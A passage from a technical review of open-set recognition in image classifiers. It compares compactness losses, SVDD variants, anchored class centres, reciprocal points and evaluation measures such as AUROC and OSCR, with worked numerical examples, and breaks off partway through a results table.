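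A classifier may need only a few stand-in images to learn to reject unknown ones. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise one class of ImageNet photographs and reject 29 others. They drew the stand-ins from a larger version of the dataset, excluding all the test classes. With the full set of stand-ins, an ordinary two-class classifier reached an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier method. It also beat the earlier methods with 64 stand-ins.

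Training with only 64 stand-ins worked well, which is surprising if unknown inputs are scattered thinly over a vast space. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few photographs are enough because each contains many informative details, from fine textures to whole shapes. When they blurred the 64 stand-ins to remove fine detail, performance dropped quickly. Stand-ins from one class also worked well, although more variety generally helped.

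The stand-ins and the test unknowns came from the same family of datasets, so the experiment shows only that 64 photographs can represent similar photographs, not every unknown input. On handwritten digits, an ordinary classifier did worse than one designed to keep the known class compact.

### Unlabelled data that includes known classes

The inputs a classifier receives in use are the most relevant source of unknowns, but many of them belong to known classes. Data-Driven Confidence Minimization, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2024, lowers the classifier's confidence on unlabelled data even if some of that data belongs to known classes.

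This sounds self-defeating, since training pulls the same kind of image towards its own class in one part of the loss and towards equal probabilities in the other. A short calculation shows why it can work. Suppose that a share κ of the unlabelled data is known, that it has the same distribution as the labelled data, and that the unknown inputs do not overlap with it. If the confidence term has weight λ, the best probability for the correct class of a known input is

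(1 + λκ/K) / (1 + λκ)

With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the best probability for the correct class on a known input is 0.82. On an unknown input, only the confidence term applies, so the best probability for each class is 0.10. The classifier is somewhat less confident on known inputs, but they remain easy to separate from unknown ones.

The calculation assumes the network is flexible enough to reach these values everywhere. If unknown inputs are very rare in the unlabelled data, there may be too few for the network to learn the difference. If the network represents a fox and a dog almost identically, it will give both an intermediate confidence. The developer also has to collect inputs before training, and may have to do so again when the kinds of unknown inputs change.

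### Guaranteeing low confidence over whole regions

All these losses act on particular examples, so a confident region between them can survive training. Some classifiers come with a proof that it cannot. Hein and colleagues give one for radial basis function networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. These terms vanish with distance. Let α be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Then every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r from x to the nearest training example satisfies

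r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With γ = 1, α = 100, ten classes and ε = 0.01, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 when r is at least 2.64. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to achieve something similar with ordinary neural networks.

Meinke and Hein's *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (2020) combines a ReLU network with two simple density models, one for known inputs and a broader one for unknown inputs. The final probability of class k is

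(p_in(x) p_k(x) + p_out(x) / K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where p_k(x) is the network's own output. If p_out is 99 times p_in and there are ten classes, the result cannot exceed 0.109 even if the network is completely certain. Far from the training data, p_in becomes negligible next to p_out, so the confidence must approach 1/K. The guarantee is only as useful as the density models, which may give unfamiliar photographs a high p_in.

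In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein instead calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence anywhere in a small box around each stand-in. They use interval bound propagation, which tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network. For example, if a score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, it must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Training then lowers the upper limit on confidence, whereas ACET lowers only the highest confidence its search finds.

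They report little loss of accuracy, whereas certified protection against adversarial examples typically reduces it substantially. One likely reason is that the network's output only has to be stable around unknown inputs, so it can remain sensitive to small details in known ones. But a guarantee for a box around one photograph of a fox does not cover other fox photographs outside that box.

### When rejection carries over

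Classifiers often learn to reject one kind of unknown input but still accept another. Lee and colleagues tested this using real images as stand-ins for unknown inputs. The last two columns show the share of unknown images rejected when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

| Known classes | Stand-ins | Test unknowns | Ordinary training | With stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% |
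| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Random noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

A network trained to classify house numbers, with photographs of objects as stand-ins for the unknown, can learn to treat anything without a digit as unknown. If the two datasets are swapped, the network can learn to reject the stand-ins just by detecting digits, which does not help it recognise a bedroom or noise as unknown. The score in the third row is almost perfect, so a developer who tested only on house numbers would miss the problem.

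Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Training a digit classifier to reject handwritten letters also made it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it to reject the photographs did not make it reject letters. They attribute this to how closely letters resemble digits. A classifier can reject photographs by an obvious difference such as background texture, but to reject letters it has to learn more precisely what makes something a digit.

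Similarity to the known classes therefore helps, but the experiments with boundary samples show that it isn't enough. The stand-ins also need to differ from one another in many ways, so that no single shortcut separates them all from the known classes. This variety may also reduce the loss of features that Yang and colleagues describe, because recognising varied stand-ins can require features that the network doesn't need for telling the known classes apart.

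Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2020 and used small images and, by current standards, small networks. Their percentages are poor predictors of a modern classifier's performance, especially if it was pretrained on a huge and varied dataset. Neither the identity between volume and noise nor the risk that a classifier learns a shortcut depends on the network.

For photographs, a sensible training set would combine images that closely resemble the known classes, a variety of other images, noise with its worst-case neighbours and, ideally, images from the classifier's actual use. The developer can leave out one source at a time, retrain, and measure how many images from that source the classifier accepts. If it accepts the house numbers again when they are left out, the remaining stand-ins were not varied enough to cover them, and the classifier may also accept other kinds of images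 that nobody collected.

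## Losses and models that keep each class region compact

A classifier trained on stand-in unknowns may still accept kinds of input that the developer didn't think to include. Another way to limit the accepted region is to give each known class a region with a simple shape, such as a sphere, and penalise the region's size. A sphere's volume can be calculated from its radius, so it doesn't need to be estimated, and most methods of this kind train only on known examples.

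### The smallest sphere around the data

Support vector data description (SVDD), a method by Tax and Duin, looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of a class's training examples. For n examples x_i, it chooses the centre c and the radius R that minimise

R² + (1 / (νn)) × (ξ_1 + … + ξ_n)

Each slack term ξ_i is the amount by which the squared distance from x_i to c exceeds R², or zero if the example lies inside the sphere.

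The parameter ν sets the share of examples outside the sphere. If k examples are outside, lowering R² by a tiny amount reduces the first term by that amount and raises the second by k/(νn) times that amount, so shrinking the sphere lowers the loss as long as k is below νn. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the sphere shrinks until about 50 examples are on or beyond its surface.

This is close to Turner's sum. The volume V of a sphere of radius R in d dimensions is proportional to R^d, so R² is proportional to V^(2/d), a root transform of the volume. The slack terms replace the training error, and the fixed shape reduces the need for a complexity penalty.

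However, slack grows with distance, whereas an error rate counts every rejected example equally. SVDD's centre is a weighted average of the examples on or outside the surface, and no example can have a weight above 1/(νn). This cap limits how much an outlier can shift the centre, but it is less effective when there are few examples. For the ten cats on the two-pixel grid, nine in a block and one stray, the circle at ν = 0.1 contains all ten and has an area of about 127, compared with 14 for a circle around the block alone. Raising ν to 0.2 leaves the centre halfway between the stray and the far corner of the block, because the stray can still have half of the total weight. With 1,000 cats and ν = 0.05, a single stray would have at most 2% of the weight.

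A sphere is also a poor fit for most classes, so SVDD often uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The method then accepts an input if a weighted sum of its similarities to certain training examples is above a positive threshold. The accepted region can be curved or consist of several pieces, but it is always bounded because every similarity approaches zero far from the data. If γ is very large, the region breaks up into small pieces around single examples.

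### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the kernel with a neural network φ. Its simpler version has no radius and minimises

(average of ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² over the training examples) + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

After training, the developer accepts inputs whose features lie within some distance of c.

The network could collapse by mapping every possible input to c. The distance term would then be zero and the sphere would have no volume, but the classifier would accept everything. For example, if the network is φ(x) = wx + b and c is 3, setting w = 0 and b = 3 maps every input to c. Without the offset b, the network can't collapse this way. Trained on the inputs 1 and 2 with a negligible weight penalty, it settles at w = 1.8, and the smallest sphere around c that contains both features accepts inputs from 1 to 2.33.

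Deep SVDD therefore uses no offsets in any layer. Two more rules close off other routes to the same collapse:

- The developer fixes c before training, and not at zero. A network without offsets outputs zero when all its weights are zero, so it could collapse onto a centre at zero. It could also do so if training were free to move c. Ruff and colleagues used the average output of the untrained network on training examples.
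- The activation functions should have no upper or lower limit that the network can exploit. A sigmoid levels off at 1, so a large weight on a feature that is positive in every training example produces an output close to 1 for all of them. Later layers can use this constant as an offset. ReLU has no upper limit, which avoids the problem for such features.

These rules are awkward to apply to modern architectures. Normalisation layers usually include learned offsets, and the position encodings in a vision transformer are constants that could act as offsets too.

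The rules also do not guarantee a small accepted region. Suppose an input has two features and x₁ + x₂ = 3 for every training example. The network φ(x) = x₁ + x₂ has no offset and no zero weights, yet it maps every training example to c = 3, along with inputs such as (1000, −997). The sphere in feature space has shrunk to a point, but the inputs it accepts form an infinite line.

### Slabs between two planes

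A linear support vector machine (SVM) assigns each class a half-space bounded by a plane. The 1-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only inputs that fall between the two.

The planes start at the two extremes of the positive examples. Let t be the width of the slab divided by the width that just contains those examples. The main part of the penalty on the slab is

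t + 1/t

which equals 2 when t is 1, and 2.5 when the slab is either twice or half that width. Optional terms control how much space to leave around each plane. A greedy search moves the planes to reduce the sum of this penalty and the training error.

In the cat and dog example, an animal's mass plus twice its snout length, x₁ + 2x₂, was 38 for a typical dog. A slab that accepts values from 24 to 60 as dogs rejects the horse, at 560, but accepts an animal that weighs as much as a mouse and has a 15-centimetre snout. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that a slab still occupies an infinite part of the space.

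Scheirer and colleagues argue that the open space risk is nevertheless zero in the limit, because a slab takes up a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. In the plane, a strip one unit wide through the centre covers about 6% of a disc with a radius of 10, and 0.6% of a disc with a radius of 100. V therefore becomes small, but their definition of open space risk divides by the size of the accepted region, not the ball. If the known data fit inside the smaller disc, about 90% of the strip within the larger one is open space, so the risk is about 0.9 and approaches 1 as the larger disc grows.

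The second plane still helped in practice. Scheirer and colleagues tested their machines on 88 object classes, training on one class and a few images from five others, and on a larger set of 212 classes. The machines had significantly higher F-measures than other linear SVMs in all but one comparison.

### When a kernel machine has a finite region

Scheirer and colleagues later proposed a stronger requirement, compact abating probability. The probability of belonging to a known class must fall as an input moves away from the training data. For example, if this probability is at most exp(−r) at a distance r from the nearest training example, a threshold of 0.01 rejects every input more than 4.6 units away. Their classifier first applies a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, which keeps the accepted region finite, and then a binary SVM that separates the class from the other known classes.

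Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, found a simpler condition for ordinary SVMs with an RBF kernel. Such a machine accepts x if

Σ y_i α_i K(x_i, x) + b > 0

where y_i is 1 for a positive training example and −1 for a negative one, α_i is its weight, and b is a constant called the bias. Far from all the examples, every K is close to zero, so the sign of b decides the answer. If b is negative, the accepted region is finite, and if b is positive, it is infinite. If b is exactly zero, the result depends on the training data.

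Suppose there is one positive example at 0 and one negative example at 3, with α = γ = 1. With b = −0.1, the machine accepts inputs from −1.52 to 1.34. With b = 0.1, it accepts every input except those from 1.66 to 4.52.

Their method, also known as Open-Set SVM, adds the bias to the usual SVM objective:

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the slack terms) + λb

Here w is the weight vector and C sets the penalty for errors on the training examples. Raising λ tends to lower the bias, and Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that some λ makes it negative for the RBF kernel when C is at least 1. They search for λ on validation data and discard any setting that gives a non-negative bias. They cannot prove that the chosen setting will also give a negative bias on the full training set, although it always did in their experiments.

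Many ordinary SVMs already meet the condition of a negative bias. The bias was usually negative when an SVM separated one class from all the others, but was negative only about half the time when it separated two individual classes. The researchers suggest the difference arises because examples of several other classes tend to surround the positive ones. Across about twenty datasets, their method ranked first on most measures, closely followed by two methods based on extreme value theory, one of which does not guarantee a finite region.

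A negative bias does not make the region small. Let A be the total weight of the positive examples. The sum above can't exceed A exp(−γr²) + b at a distance r from the nearest of them, so every accepted input lies within

√(ln(A/|b|) / γ)

of a positive example. With A = 1 and b = −0.1, this distance is 1.52 if γ is 1, but 152 if γ is 0.0001. The developer therefore has to look at γ as well as b.

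### Anchored class centres

Deep classifiers can use the same idea with one centre per class. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix these centres before training. With N known classes, the network outputs N scores, and the anchor of each class is the point where its own score is 10 and all the others are 0. Let d_j be the distance from an example's scores to the anchor of class j. For an example of class y, the loss is

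log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

The first part, the tuplet loss, requires the example to be closer to the correct anchor than to the others. The second part, the anchor loss, pulls the example towards the correct anchor and has a weight λ of 0.1.

To classify a new input, the network computes a rejection score for each class:

d_j × (1 − softmin_j)

where softmin is softmax applied to the negated distances, so the nearest anchor gets the largest share. If the lowest rejection score is above a threshold, the answer is "unknown".

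The table shows these quantities for three known classes. The losses assume that the correct class is the first one.

| Class scores | Distance to the first anchor | Tuplet loss | 0.1 × anchor loss | Lowest rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 90 | 0.0001 | 9.00 | 0.005 |

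The last row shows why the anchor loss is necessary. At 90 units from the correct anchor, the tuplet loss is almost zero because the other anchors are even further away. The anchor loss is large at that distance, so training pulls known examples back towards the correct anchor.

But the rejection score has the same weakness as the tuplet loss. Miller and colleagues say that inputs further from the centres are more likely to be rejected, yet (100, 0, 0) has a much lower rejection score than the origin. With a threshold of 1, the classifier would accept inputs along this axis until the first score reached about 11,000. The accepted region is finite in the space of class scores, but very large. A developer can avoid this by also rejecting any input whose plain distance to the nearest anchor exceeds a limit.

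This may matter little for ordinary photographs, since unfamiliar ones tend to produce weak signals and land nearer the origin, but it matters more for images optimised to get a high score.

Both parts of the loss contributed to the results. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the tuplet loss alone gave an AUROC of 0.717, the anchor loss alone 0.749, and the two together 0.772. Letting training move the centres reduced the combined score to 0.764. Accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same as with cross-entropy.

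The clusters still overlapped heavily with the unknown inputs. Miller and colleagues compared the distances of known and unknown images from the nearest centre, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. On TinyImageNet, their loss reduced this coefficient only from 0.984 to 0.913.

### Reciprocal points

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, take the opposite approach. Instead of a centre for cats, their network learns a reciprocal point that represents everything that is not a cat. The further an input's features are from this point, the more likely the input is to be a cat. The probability of class k is

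p_k = exp(γ d_k) / (exp(γ d_1) + … + exp(γ d_N))

where d_k is the squared distance from the input's features to the reciprocal point of class k, averaged if the class has several such points.

Cross-entropy on these probabilities would push the known classes outwards without limit. With one point per class, the full loss for an example of class k is therefore

−log p_k + λ (d_k − R_k)²

The network learns the margin R_k along with its weights, and the second term holds each known class at roughly that distance from its reciprocal point. Chen and colleagues expect the known classes to settle around the edge of the feature space and unknown inputs to fall in the middle.

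The second term made a large difference on a dataset of aircraft photographs with 180 known types and 120 unknown ones. With λ = 0, the AUROC was 0.646, below the 0.771 of an ordinary softmax classifier. With λ = 0.1, it was 0.831, and accuracy on the known types also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. At λ = 1, both figures were slightly lower than at λ = 0.1. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the term had almost no effect.

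Chen and colleagues' rule for accepting inputs does not bound the accepted region, although they describe the feature space as bounded. The rule treats an input as known if its features are far enough from at least one reciprocal point. Suppose there is a single feature, with reciprocal points at −1 and 1 and a threshold of 9 on the squared distance. The classifier rejects values between −2 and 2 as unknown and accepts all others, however far from zero. The method therefore depends on unknown inputs having small features, and it treats an input that activates the network unusually strongly as known.

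The next table compares the two methods with an ordinary softmax classifier. All three use the same kind of small network, and each figure is an AUROC averaged over five random choices of classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Softmax | Class Anchor Clustering | Reciprocal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 handwritten digits | 4 other digits | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| 6 house-number digits | 4 other digits | 0.886 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
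| 6 CIFAR-10 classes | 4 other CIFAR-10 classes | 0.677 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| 4 CIFAR-10 classes | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.832 |
| 20 TinyImageNet classes | 180 other TinyImageNet classes | 0.577 | 0.760 | 0.688 |

Both methods beat softmax throughout, but small differences between them mean little, because scores for the same method can vary widely between papers. For C2AE, an earlier method based on an autoencoder, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.748 on TinyImageNet, while Miller and colleagues list 0.581. Using a larger network also raised the AUROC of reciprocal points on TinyImageNet to 0.809, a bigger gain than many changes of loss achieve.

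*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that adds a generator, which produces images close to the reciprocal points but realistic enough to pass for images of known classes. Training on these images means using stand-ins for unknown inputs again, which raises the question of how much of the boundary the generator covers.

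### Several outputs for each class

The competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL) of Kardan and Stanley gives each class ω output units instead of one, and applies softmax across the units of all classes. It uses no centres or radii. For a training example, the target is 1/ω for every unit of the correct class and 0 for the rest. After training, the score of a class is the product of its units' outputs, multiplied by ω^ω so that the highest possible score is 1.

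For a fixed sum, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. A class therefore gets a high score only if its units agree. Here is an example with two classes and ω = 2:

| Input | Cat units | Dog units | Sum for "cat" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training cats | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Far from them | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An ordinary classifier that added the outputs would be equally confident about both inputs.

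The output units start with different random weights, and training makes their outputs match only on the training examples. Because softmax outputs add up to 1, one unit's output can rise only if others fall. Kardan and Stanley argue that this keeps the units different. When they removed the softmax in a two-dimensional test, the units became alike and the network overgeneralised again.

For ReLU networks, the theorem by Hein and colleagues supports this explanation. Far out along almost any ray, a single output receives nearly all the probability. In COOL, each class has several output units, so the class's other units approach zero and so does the product. This result requires the units to have different weights in the outermost regions. If the differences are small, the score may not drop until very far from the data.

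Kardan and Stanley tested COOL on handwritten digits with ω = 10. They trained a small generator to produce images that the classifier would assign to a chosen digit with over 99% confidence. It succeeded in all 200 attempts against an ordinary network, after fewer than 13 updates on average. Against COOL, it succeeded in 47% of attempts and needed more than 5,000 updates on average. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 99.18% for COOL and 99.14% for the ordinary network.

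Part of this improvement comes from the stricter scoring. With ten units in perfect agreement, the score is the tenth power of the sum of their outputs, so a score of 0.99 requires a sum of 0.999. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that each network accepts the same share of real digits.

Kardan and Stanley also propose a measure of overgeneralisation called extended empirical risk. The developer divides the known classes into groups and trains a separate network on each group. Every test example then goes through all the networks, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The error rate of this combined classifier is the extended empirical risk. If the networks trained on other classes give high scores across too much of the input space, they will often score higher than the network trained on the correct class.

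The table shows the accuracy of five combined networks, each trained on two of the ten classes.

| Network and images | Ordinary outputs | COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST test images | 64.4% | 82.2% |
| Convolutional, MNIST test images | 79.4% | 87.6% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 training images | 64.2% | 74.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 test images | 48.6% | 47.1% |

On CIFAR-10, COOL fitted its regions more closely to the training images but did slightly worse on new ones. The regions seem to have been too tight, so they covered too few genuine test images. The developer can loosen them by using fewer units per class or by raising the scores to a power below 1.

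Extended empirical risk needs no threshold and no data beyond the training classes, but it only compares networks with one another. If the network for 0 and 1 scores a 7 at 0.90 and the network for 6 and 7 scores it at 0.95, the answer counts as correct, although the first network has overgeneralised. The measure also uses no inputs from outside the dataset, so a low value does not show that the classifier would reject noise or a photograph.

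### What a bounded region is worth

For images, a finite accepted region doesn't show that a classifier limits what it accepts. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so even a classifier that accepts every possible image (V = 1) has a finite accepted region.

The same is true of many feature spaces. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that if the inputs and activation functions are bounded, all features fit inside some box. A developer can then make any classifier answer "unknown" outside that box and call its accepted region bounded. Since no input produces features outside the box, the classifier still gives every input the same answer as before.

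A tight bound in feature space is more useful, but which inputs it excludes depends on the network. In the example with x₁ + x₂ = 3, the bound was as tight as possible and still accepted an infinite line of inputs. Feature collapse has the same effect in larger networks. Compactness losses may make it worse, since they reward the network for discarding differences between examples of a class, and some of those differences might have distinguished a fox from a dog.

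Newer objectives allow more flexible shapes than a sphere but still have this dependence. The coding rate, which the 2026 work on distributed learning still uses, measures a class's spread in every direction. The ellipsoid loss that Braun and colleagues proposed for regression in 2025 could also be used to fit an ellipsoid around a class's features. If a class has a half-width of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in nine others, an ellipsoid with those half-axes has a billionth of the volume of a sphere with radius 1.

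A developer with a good pretrained network may do better to leave its features unchanged and fit an ellipsoid or an SVDD region to each class. Yang and colleagues found in their experiment that retraining on the known classes can make images from other fields much harder to reject. Unchanged features do little to exclude unseen classes from the same field, so a developer who expects such classes should probably also train on stand-ins from that field.

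## Testing whether overgeneralisation has fallen

To find out whether a penalty makes a classifier accept fewer unknown inputs, a developer has to compare two networks that differ only in the penalty, because a low training loss does not show this. Both networks need the same architecture, training images and length of training, and equally careful tuning, since a difference in any of these can look like an effect of the penalty.

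### Choosing the unknown inputs

The usual method is to remove whole classes from a dataset, train on the rest and treat the removed classes as unknown. This is repeated with several random choices of classes, as Miller and colleagues did. The removed classes are closely related to the known ones, as foxes are to dogs, and are usually the hardest to reject. A full test also includes images from other datasets and noise, with a separate result for each group because good results on a large set of noise images can hide a failure on foxes.

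Sibling classes also vary in difficulty. *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) chose easy and hard unknown classes for ImageNet by their distance from the known classes in the dataset's category tree. For birds, it used 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 lower on the hard ImageNet classes than on the easy ones. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006, so the choice of held-out classes matters much more than their number.

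Several mistakes can make the test too easy or wrong. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a comparison of about 40 methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) removed 1,203 images from one set of unknowns because they overlapped with the known classes. They also left out two popular datasets whose images contain obvious artefacts, which a network can detect without using the subject of the image. In the previous version of their benchmark, some test classes had also been used in training as stand-ins for unknowns, so part of the test was ordinary classification. Pretraining causes the same problem. Vaze and colleagues note that the vision transformer they tested had been pretrained on labelled examples of their "unknown" classes.

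Finally, the test should include known classes in unfamiliar conditions. A classifier trained to accept fewer inputs may reject a blurred photograph of a dog, even though dogs are a known class. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images as known, the AUROC of an ordinary ImageNet classifier fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on the harder unknowns.

### One small example

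Suppose that the test set has 20 known and 10 unknown images, and that each network gives every image an acceptance score. Here are the images in order of score, highest first:

| Network | Order of the images | Known images with the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 10 known, 4 unknown, 10 known, 6 unknown | All of the first 10, 9 of the second 10 |
| With the penalty | 17 known, 6 unknown, 3 known, 4 unknown | 16 of the first 17, 2 of the last 3 |

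Accuracy on the known classes ignores the scores. It is 19/20, or 95%, without the penalty and 18/20, or 90%, with it.

AUROC compares every known image with every unknown one, which makes 200 pairs. The known image has the higher score in 160 pairs without the penalty and 182 with it, so the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

To measure the false positive rate at 95% coverage, the developer lowers the threshold until the network accepts 19 of the 20 known images, then counts the unknown images that score above it. The ordinary network accepts 4 out of 10 unknown images and the penalised network accepts 6 out of 10. The penalised network does worse because it gives three known images, perhaps all wolfhounds, lower scores than most of the unknown ones, and the threshold has to be low enough to accept at least two of those three.

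Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each acceptance threshold, it plots the share of known images that the network both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts. At the right-hand end, where the threshold is low enough for the network to accept everything, the curve's height equals the network's accuracy on known images.

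| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | **95%** | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | **0.91** |
| Unknown images accepted at 95% coverage | **40%** | 60% |
| OSCR curve with no unknown images accepted | 50% | **80%** |
| OSCR curve with 40% of unknown images accepted | **95%** | 80% |
| Area under the OSCR curve | 0.77 | **0.84** |

The two curves cross, so which network is better depends on the use. The penalised network is better when accepting even one unknown image would do serious harm, and the ordinary network is better when the system must accept nearly every known image.

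AUROC and OSCR can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Vaze and colleagues scored one network by its highest softmax probability and by its highest raw class score. The raw score had the higher AUROC, 0.696 compared with 0.689, but the lower OSCR, 0.507 compared with 0.514. The size of an improvement also depends on the threshold. In the digit experiment of Dhamija and colleagues, with Devanagari characters as unknowns, the Entropic loss was 88 percentage points ahead of ordinary training when 1% of the unknowns were accepted as known, but only 8 points ahead when 10% were.

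The false positive rate also depends on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positives, so their rate is the share of known images that the network rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknowns. With only ten unknowns, it must reject all of them to reach 95%. By this definition, the ordinary network has a rate of 50% and the penalised one 15%, which reverses their order in the table.

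All of these measures except accuracy depend on the order of the scores, not their size. This helps when comparing two networks, which may use very different scales. Dhamija and colleagues criticise a common alternative, a plot of accuracy against confidence. On such a plot, one of their comparison methods appeared to improve when they squared its scores.

Measuring very low false positive rates requires a large test set. If 1% of unknown images may be wrongly accepted as known, 500 unknown images allow only five mistakes, and one more or less changes the result noticeably.

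### Why a smaller V proves little

V can fall without any improvement on realistic inputs, as the CEDA networks of Hein and colleagues show. Training on noise removed the networks' confidence on noise but hardly changed it on unfamiliar objects. With a threshold between 0.1 and 0.7, uniform sampling would have indicated a much smaller accepted region, but the networks would still have accepted most of the unfamiliar objects.

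V also falls when a classifier rejects more inputs of every kind, known and unknown. In the small example, the ordinary network can reject every unknown image if its threshold accepts only the ten highest-scoring known images. This halves coverage and needs no new training. The two networks therefore have to be compared at the same coverage, even if the penalised one has an "unknown" output that sets its own threshold.

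The estimate of V may be wrong. Training that repeatedly lowers one estimate may reduce overgeneralisation only where that estimate samples, leaving, for example, long spikes that random directions miss. A check after training should use fresh samples and, if possible, a different method. If V is measured in a learned feature space, a further check is needed because the network can shrink V just by stretching that space.

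Zhang and colleagues define open space risk in a way that avoids volume. They replace the uniform measure with the distribution of unknown inputs:

accepted share of unknown inputs / (accepted share of unknown inputs + accepted share of known inputs)

At 95% coverage, this gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 0.30 for the ordinary network and 0.39 for the penalised one. A developer can estimate this value directly from test images, but the estimate is only as representative as the unknown images in the test.

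### The strong ordinary baseline

Many specialised losses have looked better than they are because their authors compared them with a poorly trained ordinary network. In the earlier comparison of class anchors and reciprocal points, the ordinary softmax classifier had an AUROC of 0.577 on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced this widely copied figure to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. They then trained the same kind of small network for longer, using standard techniques and no special loss:

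| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, random crops | 64.3% | 0.696 | 0.507 |
| 200 passes, smoother decay of the learning rate | 77.7% | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| The same with stronger image distortions | 79.8% | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| The same with a gradual start and softened labels | 84.2% | 0.830 | 0.743 |

All rows use the highest raw class score to decide which images to accept. The last AUROC is higher than those of class anchors (0.760) and reciprocal points (0.688) in the earlier table. But those methods did not get the same improved training, so the comparison does not show that they have no benefit.

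For a fairer comparison, Vaze and colleagues also trained adversarial reciprocal points, the later version with generated images, with the improved method. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 0.782 to 0.825. Its average AUROC over six standard tests differed from the ordinary network's by 0.0003.

They suggest that the reason is the length of the feature vectors. Training with cross-entropy lengthens the features of images that the network recognises easily, while those of difficult images stay shorter. Unknown images also tend to have shorter features. The raw class scores retain this difference in length, but softmax removes much of it.

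In these experiments, more accurate classifiers also tended to be better at rejecting unknown classes. Across three methods and the standard datasets, the linear correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, across many architectures, it was 0.88 for hard unknown classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Despite this correlation, a more accurate classifier may not be better at rejecting unknowns. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50, and found no clear advantage in rejection. They suspect that the scoring methods do not suit transformers, since most were designed for convolutional networks. This result limits the claim of Vaze and colleagues, but their main lesson still applies. If a volume penalty raises the AUROC of an undertrained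 network, longer training without the penalty might have done the same.

The strong baseline does not eliminate overgeneralisation. On 100 known bird species, its AUROC was 0.883 for dissimilar unknown species but 0.793 for similar ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.787 and 0.728. The reciprocal points method had slightly higher AUROCs on ImageNet, at 0.793 and 0.740, but lower accuracy and a lower OSCR.

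### About forty methods on the same data

*OpenOOD v1.5* is useful because Zhang and colleagues tested all methods on the same datasets and reported accuracy alongside rejection. They also separated near unknowns from far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, they grouped the datasets by their difficulty for existing methods.

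The table shows a few of the results, with AUROC in the "near" and "far" columns. ASH removes many of a trained network's feature values, and the nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to training images in feature space. Both leave training unchanged. CIDER is a compactness loss that pulls each class's features together on the surface of a sphere.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | ImageNet accuracy |
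|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 95.1% | 0.760 | 0.852 | 76.2% |
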